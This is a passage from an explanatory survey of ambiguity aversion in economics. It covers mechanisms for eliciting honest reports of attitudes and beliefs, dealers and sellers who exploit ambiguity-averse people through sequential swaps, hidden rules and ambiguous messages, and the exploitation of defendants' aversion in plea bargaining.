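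This can expose a careless pretender. If Anna marks down only the ticket she wants to buy, she will look like someone who expects few red balls. A careful pretender marks down tickets on both colours, but the seller can make this expensive. He could offer Anna money to issue a ticket that pays him $100 if the ball is red. Someone with an alpha of 0.75 and an interval from 0.3 to 0.7 would want at least $60. If he offers $55, a neutral person would accept and expect to gain $5, so Anna has to refuse and give up that gain to keep up the pretence.

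Even Anna's choices on both bets cannot distinguish dislike of ambiguity from lack of knowledge, because different combinations of interval and alpha can produce the same choices. An interval from 0.2 to 0.8 with an alpha of 2/3 also makes both as-if probabilities 0.4 (for the event, 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.8). Anna could therefore defend a low offer by saying "I dislike not knowing" or "I know very little", and her choices on these bets would not reveal which was true. The difference would matter the next time she dealt with the seller, because she may be ignorant only about this urn, but a dislike of ambiguity could affect her choices about other urns too.

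If alpha is 1/2, the as-if probability is the midpoint of the interval, and the shortfall is zero however wide the interval is. A neutral person can therefore claim to know almost nothing, or almost everything, without making a choice that contradicts the claim.

### Making a false report costly

Bose and Daripa also design a truthful mechanism, a payment scheme under which a person does best by reporting honestly. To measure alpha separately from belief, the researcher creates an ambiguous bet and tells the person the range of possible odds.

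1. The person reports a value for alpha, called *a*.
2. The researcher draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. The smaller is *L* and the larger is *H*.
3. The researcher draws a third random number, *b*, also between 0 and 1.
4. If *b* is no greater than *a*, the person gets a lottery with a known chance of winning, *bL* + (1 − *b*)*H*.
5. If *b* is greater than *a*, the person gets a bet whose chance of winning is somewhere between *L* and *H*, and learns nothing more about it.

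Someone whose true alpha is α values the ambiguous bet like a known chance of α*L* + (1 − α)*H*. The lottery puts weight *b* on *L* instead of α, so the person prefers the lottery when *b* is below α and the bet when *b* is above it. An honest report therefore always gives them the one they prefer.

Suppose Anna's true alpha is 0.5, but she reports 0.75 to seem averse. The researcher draws 0.3 and 0.7, and then a *b* of 0.7. Because 0.7 is less than 0.75, Anna gets the lottery, and her chance of winning is

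0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

An honest report would have given her the ambiguous bet, which she values like a 50% chance. If the prize is $100 and she is neutral to risk, the lie costs her $8. The lie would have cost nothing if *b* had been below 0.5 or above 0.75, because an honest report would then have given her the same thing. The average cost of a false report over all possible draws is the prize multiplied by (*a* − α)²/6, or about $1.04 here. Understating alpha by the same amount has the same average cost, because she then sometimes gets the ambiguous bet when the lottery would have been better.

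The scheme works only if the report affects nothing else the person cares about. Suppose a seller sees Anna's reported alpha and charges her what the ticket with odds between 0.3 and 0.7 would be worth to someone with that alpha. If she reports 0.75 instead of her true 0.5, the price falls from $50 to $40, so she saves $10 and loses $1.04 under the scheme. If she reports 1, she saves $20 and the lie costs her only $4.17, so she does best to exaggerate as much as she can.

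A larger prize would make Anna lie less but would not stop her from lying. With a prize of $1,000, her best report is 0.62. Small lies remain worthwhile because the seller's price falls in proportion to the lie, while the cost of lying grows with its square. The researcher would do better to keep her report from the seller.

The researcher can measure the belief interval with a similar scheme. The person reports *l* and *h*, and a coin toss decides whether the researcher pays for a bet on the event or against it. An honest report has to match the as-if probabilities from both bets. If alpha is 0.75 and both are 0.4, the end points must satisfy

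0.75*l* + 0.25*h* = 0.4 and 0.25*l* + 0.75*h* = 0.6.

The only solution is *l* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.7. If alpha is 1/2, the two equations are the same, and many intervals satisfy them.

Bose and Daripa then combine the two schemes. The person reports alpha and the interval, and a random draw decides which scheme applies. Lying about alpha lowers the expected payment from the scheme for alpha and cannot raise the payment from the other, so a person whose alpha is not 1/2 does best by reporting both honestly.

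The proof assumes that people follow the alpha-maxmin model, with the same alpha for the researcher's bet as for the event of interest, and that they handle two-stage lotteries with known odds correctly. Real people may not satisfy these assumptions, and many subjects in experiments mishandle such lotteries. If people suspect that the researcher always sets the unknown chance at *L*, they will look like maxmin bettors even if they have no ambiguity aversion. The coin toss between the two belief bets must also come before anyone learns whether the event has happened, because otherwise it can act as a hedge, as a random payment rule can.

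### Mixing bets

Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, proposes a way to detect ambiguous beliefs without first measuring the attitude, provided the person is averse. The researcher picks a number *q* between 0 and 1, and the person chooses one of three options:

- a bet on the event, which wins with probability *q* if the event happens and never wins otherwise
- a bet against the event, which wins with probability 1 − *q* if the event does not happen and never wins otherwise
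- a mixture, which wins with probability *q*(1 − *q*) in either case.

For someone who acts on a single probability, the mixture's chance of winning is a weighted average of the two bets' chances, so it can't be higher than both. An ambiguity-averse person may still prefer the mixture because its odds are known. The table gives the as-if chance of winning when *q* is 0.6.

| Option | Neutral, probability 0.5 | Maxmin, interval 0.3 to 0.7 |
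|---|---|---|
| Bet on the event | 30% | 18% |
| Bet against the event | 20% | 12% |
| Mixture | 24% | 24% |

This maxmin bettor chooses the mixture whenever 1 − *q* is between 0.3 and 0.7. By varying *q*, the researcher can find both ends of the interval. For people who follow the smooth model, the researcher can find only a range inside the belief interval. For ambiguity seekers, the researcher cannot tell how wide the interval is with this method.

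A neutral person can look averse by choosing the mixture at *q* = 0.6, but gives up 6 percentage points of winning probability. The maxmin bettor can look neutral by betting on the event, but also gives up 6 points, by their own valuation. As in Bose and Daripa's scheme, someone with enough to gain outside the experiment would accept this loss.

Schmidt ran a pilot with 43 participants and a prize of €10. An urn held 90 balls, of which 30 were blue and an unknown number, from 0 to 60, had dots. When the event was drawing a dotted ball, about 45% of participants chose the mixture for at least two values of *q*, which in theory shows ambiguous beliefs. But about 15% did the same when the event was drawing a blue ball, although they knew its odds, so the method also picks up mistakes or a liking for mixtures.

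Participants chose mixtures almost as often when the event was a rise in the stock market or another participant's behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma. This suggests that the method can be useful outside urn experiments, for events whose true odds nobody can check.

### A test for misreported beliefs

People may also misreport a probability because they care about the event itself. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, gives the example of Democrats and Republicans who report very different chances that their candidate will win an election. Their beliefs may differ that much, or each side may be exaggerating even when researchers pay for accurate answers.

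Suppose a Democrat thinks the Democratic candidate has a 50% chance of winning, but would enjoy a cash prize 1.5 times as much after a victory as after a defeat. Under a standard payment scheme, the Democrat does best to multiply the odds they believe by 1.5, reporting 3 to 2 (60%) instead of even odds (50%).

To detect the exaggeration, the researcher needs an action that makes the event more likely, such as a donation to the Democratic campaign. The researcher lets the person choose between two coin tosses. One yields either both the prize and the donation or neither, and the other yields only one of them. The donation has a 50% chance in both, so the choice cannot help the candidate. But this Democrat values the prize more when victory is more likely, and so prefers the toss that pairs it with the donation.

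Tsakas proves that people who choose the toss for both or neither have reported too high a probability, and people who choose the other toss have reported one that is too low. People who report accurately are indifferent between the two. The test needs only one extra question, but it shows only the direction of the error, not its size.

The test would not expose Anna. Tsakas assumes that a person has a single probability for the event, which rules out ambiguity. More importantly, the test detects a stake in the event, while Anna's stake is in how the seller reacts to her report. If a prize is worth the same to her whichever colour comes out, she will be indifferent between the two coin tosses, and the test will treat her false report as honest.

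### When the attitude leaves no trace

A seller who distrusts reports and tests could watch how Anna negotiates, but this may not reveal her attitude either. In *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, a preliminary paper, Bade (2016) studies ambiguity-averse players who are dynamically consistent, meaning that they carry out whatever plan seemed best at the start, even a plan to decide by tossing a coin. Bade finds that games among these players have the same equilibria as games among expected-utility maximizers who may disagree about the probabilities. In such a game, an observer could explain Anna's behaviour by her beliefs alone, so it could neither support nor refute her claim to be ambiguity-averse.

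This kind of consistency is a strong requirement. An ambiguity-averse person who tosses Raiffa's coin to pick the colour and gets black has to prefer a bet on black to the known odds, although they ranked that bet lower before the toss.

Bade's alternative is a semi-consistent person, whose ranking does not change just because a coin has landed. This person foresees that they would abandon the bet on black, so they take the known odds from the start. Among such players, attitudes to ambiguity can change the equilibria substantially, and an observer has some chance of detecting those attitudes.

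The difference also affects the design of truthful mechanisms. Under the standard revelation principle, a designer who can achieve a result with some set of rules can also achieve it by asking people for information and making honesty their best reply. Bade finds that this principle holds for dynamically consistent people but must be modified for semi-consistent ones. The standard principle may therefore fail in the very cases where attitudes affect behaviour.

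### Aversion as a reason for honesty

Ambiguity aversion can also make people more honest about other things. In *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026) study a planner who sets prices or subsidies for a network of firms, for example to encourage research. The planner asks firms about their technologies one at a time, and each firm would like to distort its answer to get more favourable subsidies. But a firm doesn't know its position in the network, which determines whether it gains by overstating or understating its preference for an activity.

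The planner keeps it that way by sending the firm several signals about the network and announcing that only one is genuine. The planner chooses the false signals, or decoys, so that the firm would gain by overstating if one signal were genuine and by understating if another were. The table illustrates this with invented gains and losses relative to an honest report.

| Report | If signal 1 is genuine | If signal 2 is genuine | Worst case | Average |
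|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstate | +4 | −5 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Understate | −2 | +3 | −2 | +0.5 |

A maxmin firm looks at the worst case and reports honestly. A firm that treats the signals as equally likely understates, and an optimistic firm overstates in the hope of gaining 4. Zhang and colleagues show the same pattern in their own model, where they prove that a maxmin firm's best report is close to the truth and gets closer as the planner changes the subsidies in smaller steps.

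The proof covers only firms that scale their whole report up or down within known limits. If the planner allows a wider range of reports, a large enough lie can be profitable whichever signal is genuine, and even a maxmin firm will then misreport. The method also works only if the firm is really averse to ambiguity. Firms report their technologies, not their attitudes, and a firm that claimed to be averse but decided by averages would still understate its technology.

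### Testing for deliberate feigning

These models show when people would gain by feigning an attitude to ambiguity, but none shows that people do it. Schmidt's participants had nobody to deceive. Binmore and colleagues' subjects could sometimes gain by giving false answers, but they were answering a series of questions from researchers, not dealing with a buyer or seller who would react to a claimed attitude.

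A researcher could test directly for feigning by measuring people's attitudes in private, paying them for their choices, and then having them trade ambiguous tickets. Before each trade, they would describe their attitude in a message. Sometimes the other trader would see the message before agreeing a price, and sometimes only the researcher would. If people feign, their messages should differ from the private measure mainly when the other trader can see them.

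The same people should also take turns as buyers and sellers. Someone who fears blame for a loss on unknown odds has reason to look cautious in both roles, while someone feigning aversion to get a better price should seem averse when buying a ticket and neutral when selling one.

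## Models in which others profit from ambiguity aversion

Hiding an aversion to ambiguity can get a person a better price, but it may not help against someone who controls the unknown odds or the order in which news arrives. Theorists have studied three ways to profit from such control: making a series of offers, selling under a rule the buyer cannot see, and sending messages that could mean more than one thing.

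### Two swaps and a certain loss

Suppose Anna holds a ticket for bet C, which pays $100 if a ball drawn from Ellsberg's single urn is red or yellow. The urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Anna is risk-neutral and follows the maxmin rule, so she values each bet at its lowest expected payoff, allowing for anything from 0 to 60 black balls. A dealer draws a ball without showing it to anyone.

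1. The dealer offers to swap her ticket for bet D, which pays $100 on black or yellow, for a fee of $10. The worst case for C is that there are no yellow balls, so C is worth $33 to her. D wins with probability 2/3 and is worth $67, so she accepts.
2. An assistant looks at the ball and truthfully announces whether it is yellow. If it is, trading stops and D pays $100, as C would have done.
3. If it is not yellow, the dealer offers to give C back in exchange for D and another $10. D now pays only on black, and in the worst case there are no black balls, so it is worth nothing to her. C now pays only on red. In the worst case there are 60 black balls and red has a chance of 30/90, so C is worth $33. She accepts again.

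| Ball | If Anna had kept C | After the swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $80 |
| Black | $0 | −$20 |
| Yellow | $100 | $90 |

Anna ends up worse off whichever colour is drawn. The dealer needs no information about the urn and takes no risk as long as she accepts both offers. He could charge almost $33 each time.

Someone who follows the sure-thing principle is safe from this. C and D pay the same on yellow, so learning that the ball is not yellow cannot change which one that person prefers.

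The trick also depends on how Anna responds to news. Under prior-by-prior updating, she applies Bayes' rule separately to every probability in her set and keeps them all. If there are *b* black balls, the probability of red becomes 30/(30 + *b*), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. She could instead keep only the mixture that makes the news most likely, which is 60 black balls and no yellow ones. Black would then have a probability of 2/3, and she would refuse to swap back. But the dealer could still exploit her with the other pair of bets. If she started with a ticket on black alone, she would pay to swap it for one on red alone, and after the news she would pay to reverse the swap.

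### Whether the loss discredits the attitude

*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) uses reversals of this kind to argue against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational responses to ambiguity. They argue that anyone who defends the choices must also defend absurd behaviour, such as avoiding information or letting a sunk cost affect a later decision. They suggest that subjects expect the experimenter to work against them, misapplying a habit from dealing with opponents. The urn experiments support this only in part, since some aversion remains when experimenters remove the grounds for suspicion.

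Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the behaviour comes from an unavoidable trade-off between two attractive principles. These are dynamic consistency, or keeping to the original plan, and consequentialism, or choosing only on the basis of what can still happen, ignoring past decisions and payoffs that are no longer possible. Together they are equivalent to the sure-thing principle, so anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices has to give up at least part of one of them, and Anna gave up dynamic consistency while keeping consequentialism.

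Siniscalchi does not defend Anna's trades. He agrees with the critics that a naive person, who does not foresee changing plans, can make choices that leave them worse off in every state, and that this is not rational. He disagrees with the critics about people who do foresee the change.

### Foreseeing the second swap

If Anna knows about the announcement and the second offer, she can predict that she will want to swap back. She would end up with C again after paying fees, so she refuses the first offer and the dealer earns nothing. But she also gives up D, which she values at $33 more than C. She would pay $10 for D if she could commit to not trading again. Foresight also doesn't protect her if the dealer mentions the announcement only after the first swap.

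Anna's foresight can make her avoid free information. Suppose she can choose between C and D now, or wait until she hears whether the ball is yellow. She knows that if she waits she will choose C, so waiting is worth $33 to her, while choosing D now is worth $67. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this behavior aversion to information. Siniscalchi argues that Anna gives up the information in order to commit herself, because choosing now is the only way to make sure she gets D.

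To separate the two motives, he changes the example so that the information is useful. If Anna chooses now, she can have either C or a bet on black alone. If she waits, she can choose between them after hearing whether the ball is yellow. If she could commit to a plan, she would take C if the ball is yellow and black if it is not, which wins with probability 2/3 and is worth $67. Choosing now is worth at most $33, so the information is worth $33 to her if she can commit, which shows that she doesn't dislike the information itself. Without commitment it is worth nothing, because she knows she will switch to red when the ball is not yellow.

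Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes to avoid temptation, because the craving has a physical cause. They say that an attitude to ambiguity, by contrast, is part of how a person thinks about a problem, and the person can revise it. Siniscalchi answers that if someone has reconsidered their preferences and still holds them, calling those preferences irrational only expresses the critic's own taste.

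This reply does more to defend Anna's rationality than to protect her money, because a dealer who controls the timing can charge her up to $33 for the right to choose before the announcement. If she pays $10 and takes D, she ends up with $10 less in every state than if she had waited and then bet on black.

### Updating that preserves the plan

Anna could also protect herself by giving up consequentialism. In 2007, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed updating rules under which a person keeps only probabilities that leave the original plan optimal. After swapping C for D and hearing that the ball is not yellow, Anna could discard every mixture with fewer than 15 black balls. The lowest probability of black is then 15/45, and the lowest probability of red is 30/90. Both equal 1/3, so she has no reason to pay for the second swap.

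Anna's beliefs about the urn now depend on what she has already done, as in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example of a sunk cost. Suppose she will win $100 on a yellow ball only if she pays a fee before the draw. If the ball is not yellow, she can then bet on red or black to win $100.

- If the fee is $30, she pays it and plans to bet on black. This plan wins with probability 2/3 and is worth $37 after the fee, compared with $33 for keeping her money and betting on red.
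- If the fee is $40, the same plan is worth only $27, so she does not pay and plans to bet on red.

Once she hears that the ball is not yellow, the fee can no longer win her anything, but whether she paid it still determines which colour she bets on.

Siniscalchi does not find this example compelling, because these rules exist to make later choices fit the plan. He objects instead that they change how much ambiguity a person sees. Suppose the urn holds 30 red balls, at most 30 black ones, and the rest yellow. If yellow pays $100, one of Anna's best plans is to bet on black if she learns that the ball is not yellow. To stick to that plan once she learns this, she has to become certain that there are exactly 30 black balls. If yellow pays nothing, her best plan is to bet on red, and she can go on thinking that there are anywhere from 0 to 30 black balls. The same news about the same urn removes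 all the ambiguity in the first case but not in the second, although Ellsberg defined ambiguity by the information a person has.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that existing models do not show Ellsberg's choices to be rational. But he argues that a rational person facing ambiguity looks for robust choices, which can legitimately break the usual rules of consistency. So even theorists who take ambiguity seriously do not agree on how to respond to new information.

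### What people do after the news

Experiments have tested whether people change their minds as Anna does. *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment* (Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort, 2012) found that more subjects followed consequentialism than dynamic consistency, and that the difference was greater among ambiguity-averse subjects. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, by Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, subjects chose before and after a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both principles, and most ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied consequentialism. An earlier draft, *A Test of Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism in the Presence of Ambiguity* (2018), reports that ambiguity-averse subjects were more likely than others to abandon their original plan when the signal made this attractive.

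These results support the step the dealer relies on, since ambiguity-averse people do tend to reverse their choices after receiving news. But they do not show that people would pay for both swaps. Someone who has just paid $10 to get rid of a ticket may become suspicious when the dealer offers to sell it back.

Anna would not protect herself by telling the dealer that she is neutral. The dealer loses nothing by making the same offer to everyone, since a neutral person will refuse it and anyone who accepts reveals their attitude. To avoid the loss, Anna has to turn down at least one of the swaps, as a neutral person would.

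### Selling under a hidden rule

A seller can also create the ambiguity. *The design of ambiguous mechanisms* (Di Tillio, Kos and Messner, 2017) studies a seller who commits to a rule for selling an object but tells the buyer only that it is one of several. A working paper from 2012 gives an example. The object is worth $1 to a quarter of buyers, $2 to another quarter and $4 to the remaining half, and only the buyer knows which. A fixed price of $4 earns $2 on average, compared with $1.50 for a price of $2 and $1 for a price of $1. So the seller charges $4 and loses half the buyers. Offering a lower price to people who say they value the object less would not work, because the $4 buyers would say the same.

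Instead, the seller asks buyers to report their value, after putting one of two rules in a sealed envelope.

| Reported value | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | no sale | sale at $1 |
| $2 | sale at $1 | no sale |
| $4 | sale at $4 | sale at $4 |

A $4 buyer who claims a value of $1 gains $3 under rule 2 but nothing under rule 1, while one who claims $2 gains $3 under rule 1 but nothing under rule 2. A maxmin buyer therefore values either lie at nothing, the same as telling the truth and paying $4. The seller could charge $3.99 to break the tie. Under either rule, the seller earns $4 from half of the buyers and $1 from a quarter of them, or $2.25 per buyer on average.

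A single rule that charges $4 has to discourage both lies, so the seller must refuse everyone who reports $1 or $2. When the seller hides which of two rules applies, each rule has to discourage only one of the lies. Under each rule, the seller can then refuse one of these reports and sell to buyers who make the other.

The seller must commit to a rule before hearing the buyer's report and be able to prove afterwards which rule it was. Di Tillio and colleagues suggest leaving the rule with a third party. The buyer must also believe that either rule is possible, so the seller must earn the same on average under both. If rule 1 charged $2 for a report of $2, the seller would earn $2.50 under rule 1 and only $2.25 under rule 2. Buyers would then expect rule 1, and the $4 buyers would report $2 and save $2.

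Buyers can defeat the scheme with Raiffa's coin toss. If a buyer who values the good at $4 tosses a coin to choose between reporting $1 and $2, they have an even chance of buying for $1 under either rule, an expected gain of $1.50. The seller can prevent this by requiring buyers to report in person, because a private coin toss does not commit them to the result.

### How much the seller can take

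The scheme becomes more powerful as the number of possible values grows. Suppose a buyer's value is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The best fixed price is $50, which earns the seller $25 on average and lets a buyer with a value of $90 gain $40. The seller could instead have one possible rule for each value, under which the seller refuses anyone who reports that value and sells to everyone else at the value they report. Any report might be the one refused, so to a maxmin buyer no lie looks better than the truth. But the refused value has zero chance of being the buyer's true value, so the seller earns the full $50 on average and the buyer gains nothing.

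If there are only two possible values, hiding the rule does not help the seller, but asking an irrelevant question does. In one of the working paper's examples, buyers value the object at $1 or $3 with equal probability, and the best fixed price earns $1.50. The seller can earn $1.75 if the rule also depends on a detail unrelated to the object's value, such as whether the buyer was born on an odd or even day. This detail splits the buyers into four groups, so the seller can refuse a smaller group under each rule.

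These results assume extreme aversion. Di Tillio and colleagues show that a seller can still gain from buyers who follow the smooth model. But with the degree of aversion assumed in the three-value example, the highest price falls from $4 to about $3.65 and the average revenue falls to $2.08.

Alpha-maxmin buyers, who also give some weight to the best case, are harder to exploit. If alpha is 0.55, claiming a low value is worth 0.45 × $3 = $1.35 to a $4 buyer. The seller can then charge that buyer at most $2.65 and earns $1.58 on average, less than the $2 from a fixed price. These two rules beat the fixed price only if alpha is above 5/6. Nearly all of the subjects in Dembo and colleagues' experiment had an alpha below 0.65, so a seller facing people like them would earn less from this scheme than from a fixed price.

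Whether buyers would benefit from hiding their aversion depends on what the seller would do if it thought they were neutral. In the three-value example, it would charge $4. The $4 buyers gain nothing either way, and the $2 buyers lose their chance of paying $1. When values range from $0 to $100, the $90 buyer would gain $40 if the seller charged the fixed price of $50. But if the seller has already set the hidden rules for all buyers, one person's claim to be neutral changes nothing. The $90 buyer would then do better to act like a neutral buyer, reporting $10 and accepting the small risk of a refusal.

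Di Tillio and colleagues prove their results mathematically but do not test them on real buyers. They suggest the theory could explain why some auctioneers keep their reserve price (the lowest they will accept) secret, though they acknowledge that standard theory can explain this too. An experiment could compare what buyers report when the rule is hidden with what they report when a fair coin chooses it. Ambiguity-neutral buyers should lie about equally often in both cases, while ambiguity-averse buyers should lie less often when the rule is hidden.

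### Messages that could mean two things

Ambiguous messages can also lead someone to act against their own interests. Suppose Anna has a ticket that pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 70 red and 30 black balls is red. She knows the odds and values the ticket at $70. A dealer's assistant looks at the ball and holds up a blue or a green card. Under one code, a blue card means the ball is red and a green card means it is black. Under the other, the meanings are reversed. Anna does not know which code the assistant is using.

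Whichever card she sees, the ball is certainly red under one code and certainly black under the other. If she updates prior by prior and looks at the worst case, the ticket is now worth nothing to her, and she will sell it for $1. But she has learned nothing useful from the card, since she would have sold after seeing the other card too.

Dorian Beauchêne and colleagues studied persuasion with such messages in 2019 and called them synonyms. Anna again loses by abandoning a plan, because before seeing the card she would have planned to keep the ticket. She can protect herself by refusing to look or by committing to a choice beforehand. Claiming to be neutral would not help much, because the dealer loses nothing by showing her the card anyway.

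Bose and Renou (2014) show that a mediator who passes on messages in a deliberately ambiguous way can bring about results that people's ordinary incentives would rule out. The mediator does this by changing what people believe about one another, so the method works only with at least two people besides the mediator.

### Persuading someone who keeps to a plan

Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, ask whether a sender can gain from ambiguity even if the receiver always carries out the plan that seemed best at the start. Their applications include a lobbyist, a seller with several products, and a regulator who reports bank stress tests to an investor. In the regulator example, the banks are equally likely to be weak or healthy. The table gives the regulator's payoff first, then the investor's.

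| Banks | Cautious investment | Bold investment | Speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −4, 2 |
| Healthy | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −4, −4 |

The investor speculates if she thinks the chance that the banks are healthy is below 1/5. A fully informative test would therefore make her speculate whenever the banks were weak. Using its best unambiguous test, the regulator recommends caution whenever the banks are weak and a quarter of the time when they are healthy. After that recommendation, the chance that the banks are healthy is 1/5, just high enough to stop her speculating. The investor and the regulator each get an average payoff of 1.25.

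This amounts to using a fully informative test with probability 3/4 and otherwise an uninformative one that always recommends caution. The regulator can do better by letting a third party whose decision is ambiguous choose between these tests. Suppose the regulator and the investor would both put the chance of the informative test at 78% if they had to choose one number. The investor can follow the recommendations or speculate whenever the test recommends caution.

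| Investor's plan | Informative test | Uninformative test | Average | Value if averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the recommendations | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| Speculate instead of being cautious | 2 | −1 | 1.34 | 1.19 |

A neutral investor would speculate, because speculating has the higher average payoff. The last column uses the smooth model with one of the degrees of aversion that Cheng and colleagues consider. An investor with this degree of aversion follows the recommendations, because her payoff then depends less on which test the third party uses. The regulator can therefore use the informative test more often without causing speculation, and earns 1.28 instead of 1.25. The investor also gains, because the plan's value to her rises from 1.25 to 1.27.

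### When ambiguity helps the sender

The method works only if the sender can choose two tests that both sides would rank in the same order if the receiver followed the recommendations. An ambiguity-averse receiver acts as though the worse test were more likely than it is, so the sender can use the better one more often. If the two sides disagreed about which test was better, the receiver's caution would work against the sender.

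The sender never gains if the receiver has only two actions. To gain, the sender needs a test so informative that the receiver benefits even without making the best use of it. With two actions, a receiver who does not respond in the best way either ignores the message or does the opposite of what they should, so they cannot benefit from better information. With three or more actions, a partial response can still be useful. Cheng and colleagues study cases in which the receiver chooses one of several products or policies only when fairly sure that it is the right one, and otherwise does nothing. If the receiver is initially far enough from choosing any of them, a neutral sender can gain for almost all payoffs.

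The sender must also not be too averse to ambiguity, and must not know in advance how the ambiguity will be resolved. A regulator who knew that the third party would use the uninformative test would expect only 0.5, and would switch to the unambiguous test to get 1.25. The investor would then conclude that a regulator who kept the ambiguous test must know that the third party would use the informative one, and would speculate whenever the test recommended caution.

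The sender does not need to know exactly how averse the receiver is. Cheng and colleagues prove that when a gain is possible, some ambiguous tests still produce one even if the sender slightly misjudges the receiver's aversion. The assumption that receivers keep to their plans is more doubtful. Receivers who do so are never worse off with ambiguous messages than with no messages, but those who abandon their plans can lose, as Anna did with the cards. In the experiments on news, ambiguity-averse subjects were more likely to abandon their plans. Cheng and colleagues' paper is theoretical, so it does not show whether real receivers would behave like the investor or like Anna.

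An averse investor would do worse by hiding her attitude. If the regulator thought she was neutral, it would return to the unambiguous test, and she would get 1.25 instead of 1.27. A neutral investor, however, could gain by feigning aversion. The regulator would then use the ambiguous test, and she could speculate whenever it recommended caution, raising her average payoff from 1.25 to 1.34. The regulator's average payoff would fall to −1.66.

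## Plea bargaining: a legal analysis of exploited aversion

A prosecutor can benefit from unknown odds without creating them, because nobody knows in advance what a jury will do. In a plea bargain, a defendant pleads guilty instead of going to trial, usually in return for a shorter sentence than a court would impose after a trial. About 95% of criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas. If defendants dislike unknown odds and prosecutors do not, the sentences in these bargains may be harsher than the evidence justifies.

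### One trial against many

Segal and Stein (2005) made this argument in *Ambiguity Aversion and the Criminal Process*, which they call the first article on the subject and which later appeared in the Notre Dame Law Review. They start from the fact that neither side knows whether a particular jury will convict. The best estimate comes from a broad category of similar cases, and the two sides can use that estimate differently.

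A prosecutor handles many cases and cares mainly about the overall conviction rate. If juries convict in 60% of similar cases, the prosecutor can expect to win about 60 trials out of 100, however much the chances vary from case to case. A defendant has only one trial, and the 60% rate may be a poor guide to how that jury will judge the evidence. A defendant who is averse to ambiguity therefore treats conviction as more likely than 60%. The prosecutor does not, and can use the difference to press for a harsh plea deal.

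The prosecutor's advantage depends on a good record of past verdicts as well as on handling many cases. A new kind of charge has no such record. A change in jurors' attitudes could also affect hundreds of trials at once, and handling more cases would not protect the prosecutor from that.

### A ten-year sentence

Suppose Dan faces ten years in prison if a jury convicts him and none if it acquits him, and his chance of conviction is between 0.4 and 0.8. The prosecutor uses the average, 0.6, and so expects a trial to produce six years. Dan follows the maxmin rule, so he treats the trial as eight years and will accept any plea below that, even one nearly two years longer than the prosecutor expects from a trial.

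If the prosecutor offers just under eight years, Dan accepts. He is slightly better off by his own valuation, but he serves almost two years more than a trial would have given him on average. One hundred defendants like Dan would serve nearly 800 years in total if they took the plea, compared with about 600 if they went to trial.

Like anyone who will face unknown odds if talks fail, Dan would gain by hiding his aversion. If the prosecutor were sure he was neutral, she would have to offer just under six years, and Dan would save the whole two years. If she took him for someone who puts a weight of 3/4 on the worst case and 1/4 on the best, she would think he saw the trial as equivalent to a seven-year sentence, and he would save one year.

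But a convincing performance helps only if the prosecutor wants to avoid a trial. If trials cost the prosecutor nothing, an offer of just under eight years is best whatever Dan's attitude is, since a refusal still leads to an average of six years. Suppose instead that the prosecutor finds holding a trial as costly as losing a year of the sentence, so a trial is worth only five years to them. Let *q* be the prosecutor's estimate of the chance that Dan is a maxmin defendant and not a neutral one. Offering eight years is then worth about

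8*q* + 5(1 − *q*),

while offering six is worth about six, because either type would accept it. The harsher offer is better when *q* is above 1/3, so Dan has to persuade the prosecutor that he is probably neutral.

One way for a defendant to hide his aversion is to refuse the first offer. If the offer is 7.9 years and the refusal leads to a trial, Dan is only 0.1 years worse off by his own valuation. If the offer is seven years, he is a whole year worse off. A defendant therefore has less to lose by pretending not to be averse when the prosecutor exploits the aversion more fully.

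### Harsh pleas or a high conviction rate

Segal and Stein's prosecutor wants a high conviction rate, but harsh offers can lower it. Suppose half of 100 defendants are averse to ambiguity, like Dan, and the other half are neutral. If the prosecutor offers just under eight years, 50 plead guilty and the other 50 go to trial, where juries convict 30, for a total of 80 convictions. If the prosecutor offers just under six years, all 100 plead guilty. A prosecutor who prefers the harsh offer must therefore also care about the length of sentences.

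A formal model in Ralston, Aimone and colleagues (2023), *Prosecutor plea bargaining and conviction rate structure*, supports the same conclusion. The model varies how much a prosecutor values a conviction from a plea compared with one from a trial. When the prosecutor values pleas more, he or she offers milder ones. This increases the trial penalty, which is the extra punishment for someone convicted at trial instead of by plea. A large trial penalty alone does not show that prosecutors are exploiting anyone's aversion, since it can result from a generous offer.

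### Defence lawyers as repeat players

Most defendants bargain with the help of a defence lawyer, who may have handled hundreds of similar cases and can tell them how those cases usually end. If Dan's lawyer persuaded him to rely on the 60% average, Dan would refuse any offer above six years.

In *An Explicit Test of Plea Bargaining in the "Shadow of the Trial"*, Bushway, Redlich and Norris (2014) tested the theory that parties bargain "in the shadow of the trial", which predicts that a plea will match the sentence after a conviction multiplied by the chance of conviction. They asked 1,585 lawyers and judges to consider a hypothetical knifepoint robbery, with up to 31 files of further facts that they could open. The researchers created 16 versions by varying whether there was an eyewitness identification, a confession or a DNA match, and whether the suspect had a long criminal record.

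| Average answer | Defence lawyers (835) | Prosecutors (378) | Judges (372) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of conviction | 63.7% | 66.3% | 64.0% |
| Sentence if convicted | 10.52 years | 9.73 years | 9.99 years |
| Expected sentence from a trial | 6.87 years | 6.65 years | 6.58 years |
| Acceptable plea | 6.07 years | 6.05 years | 6.26 years |

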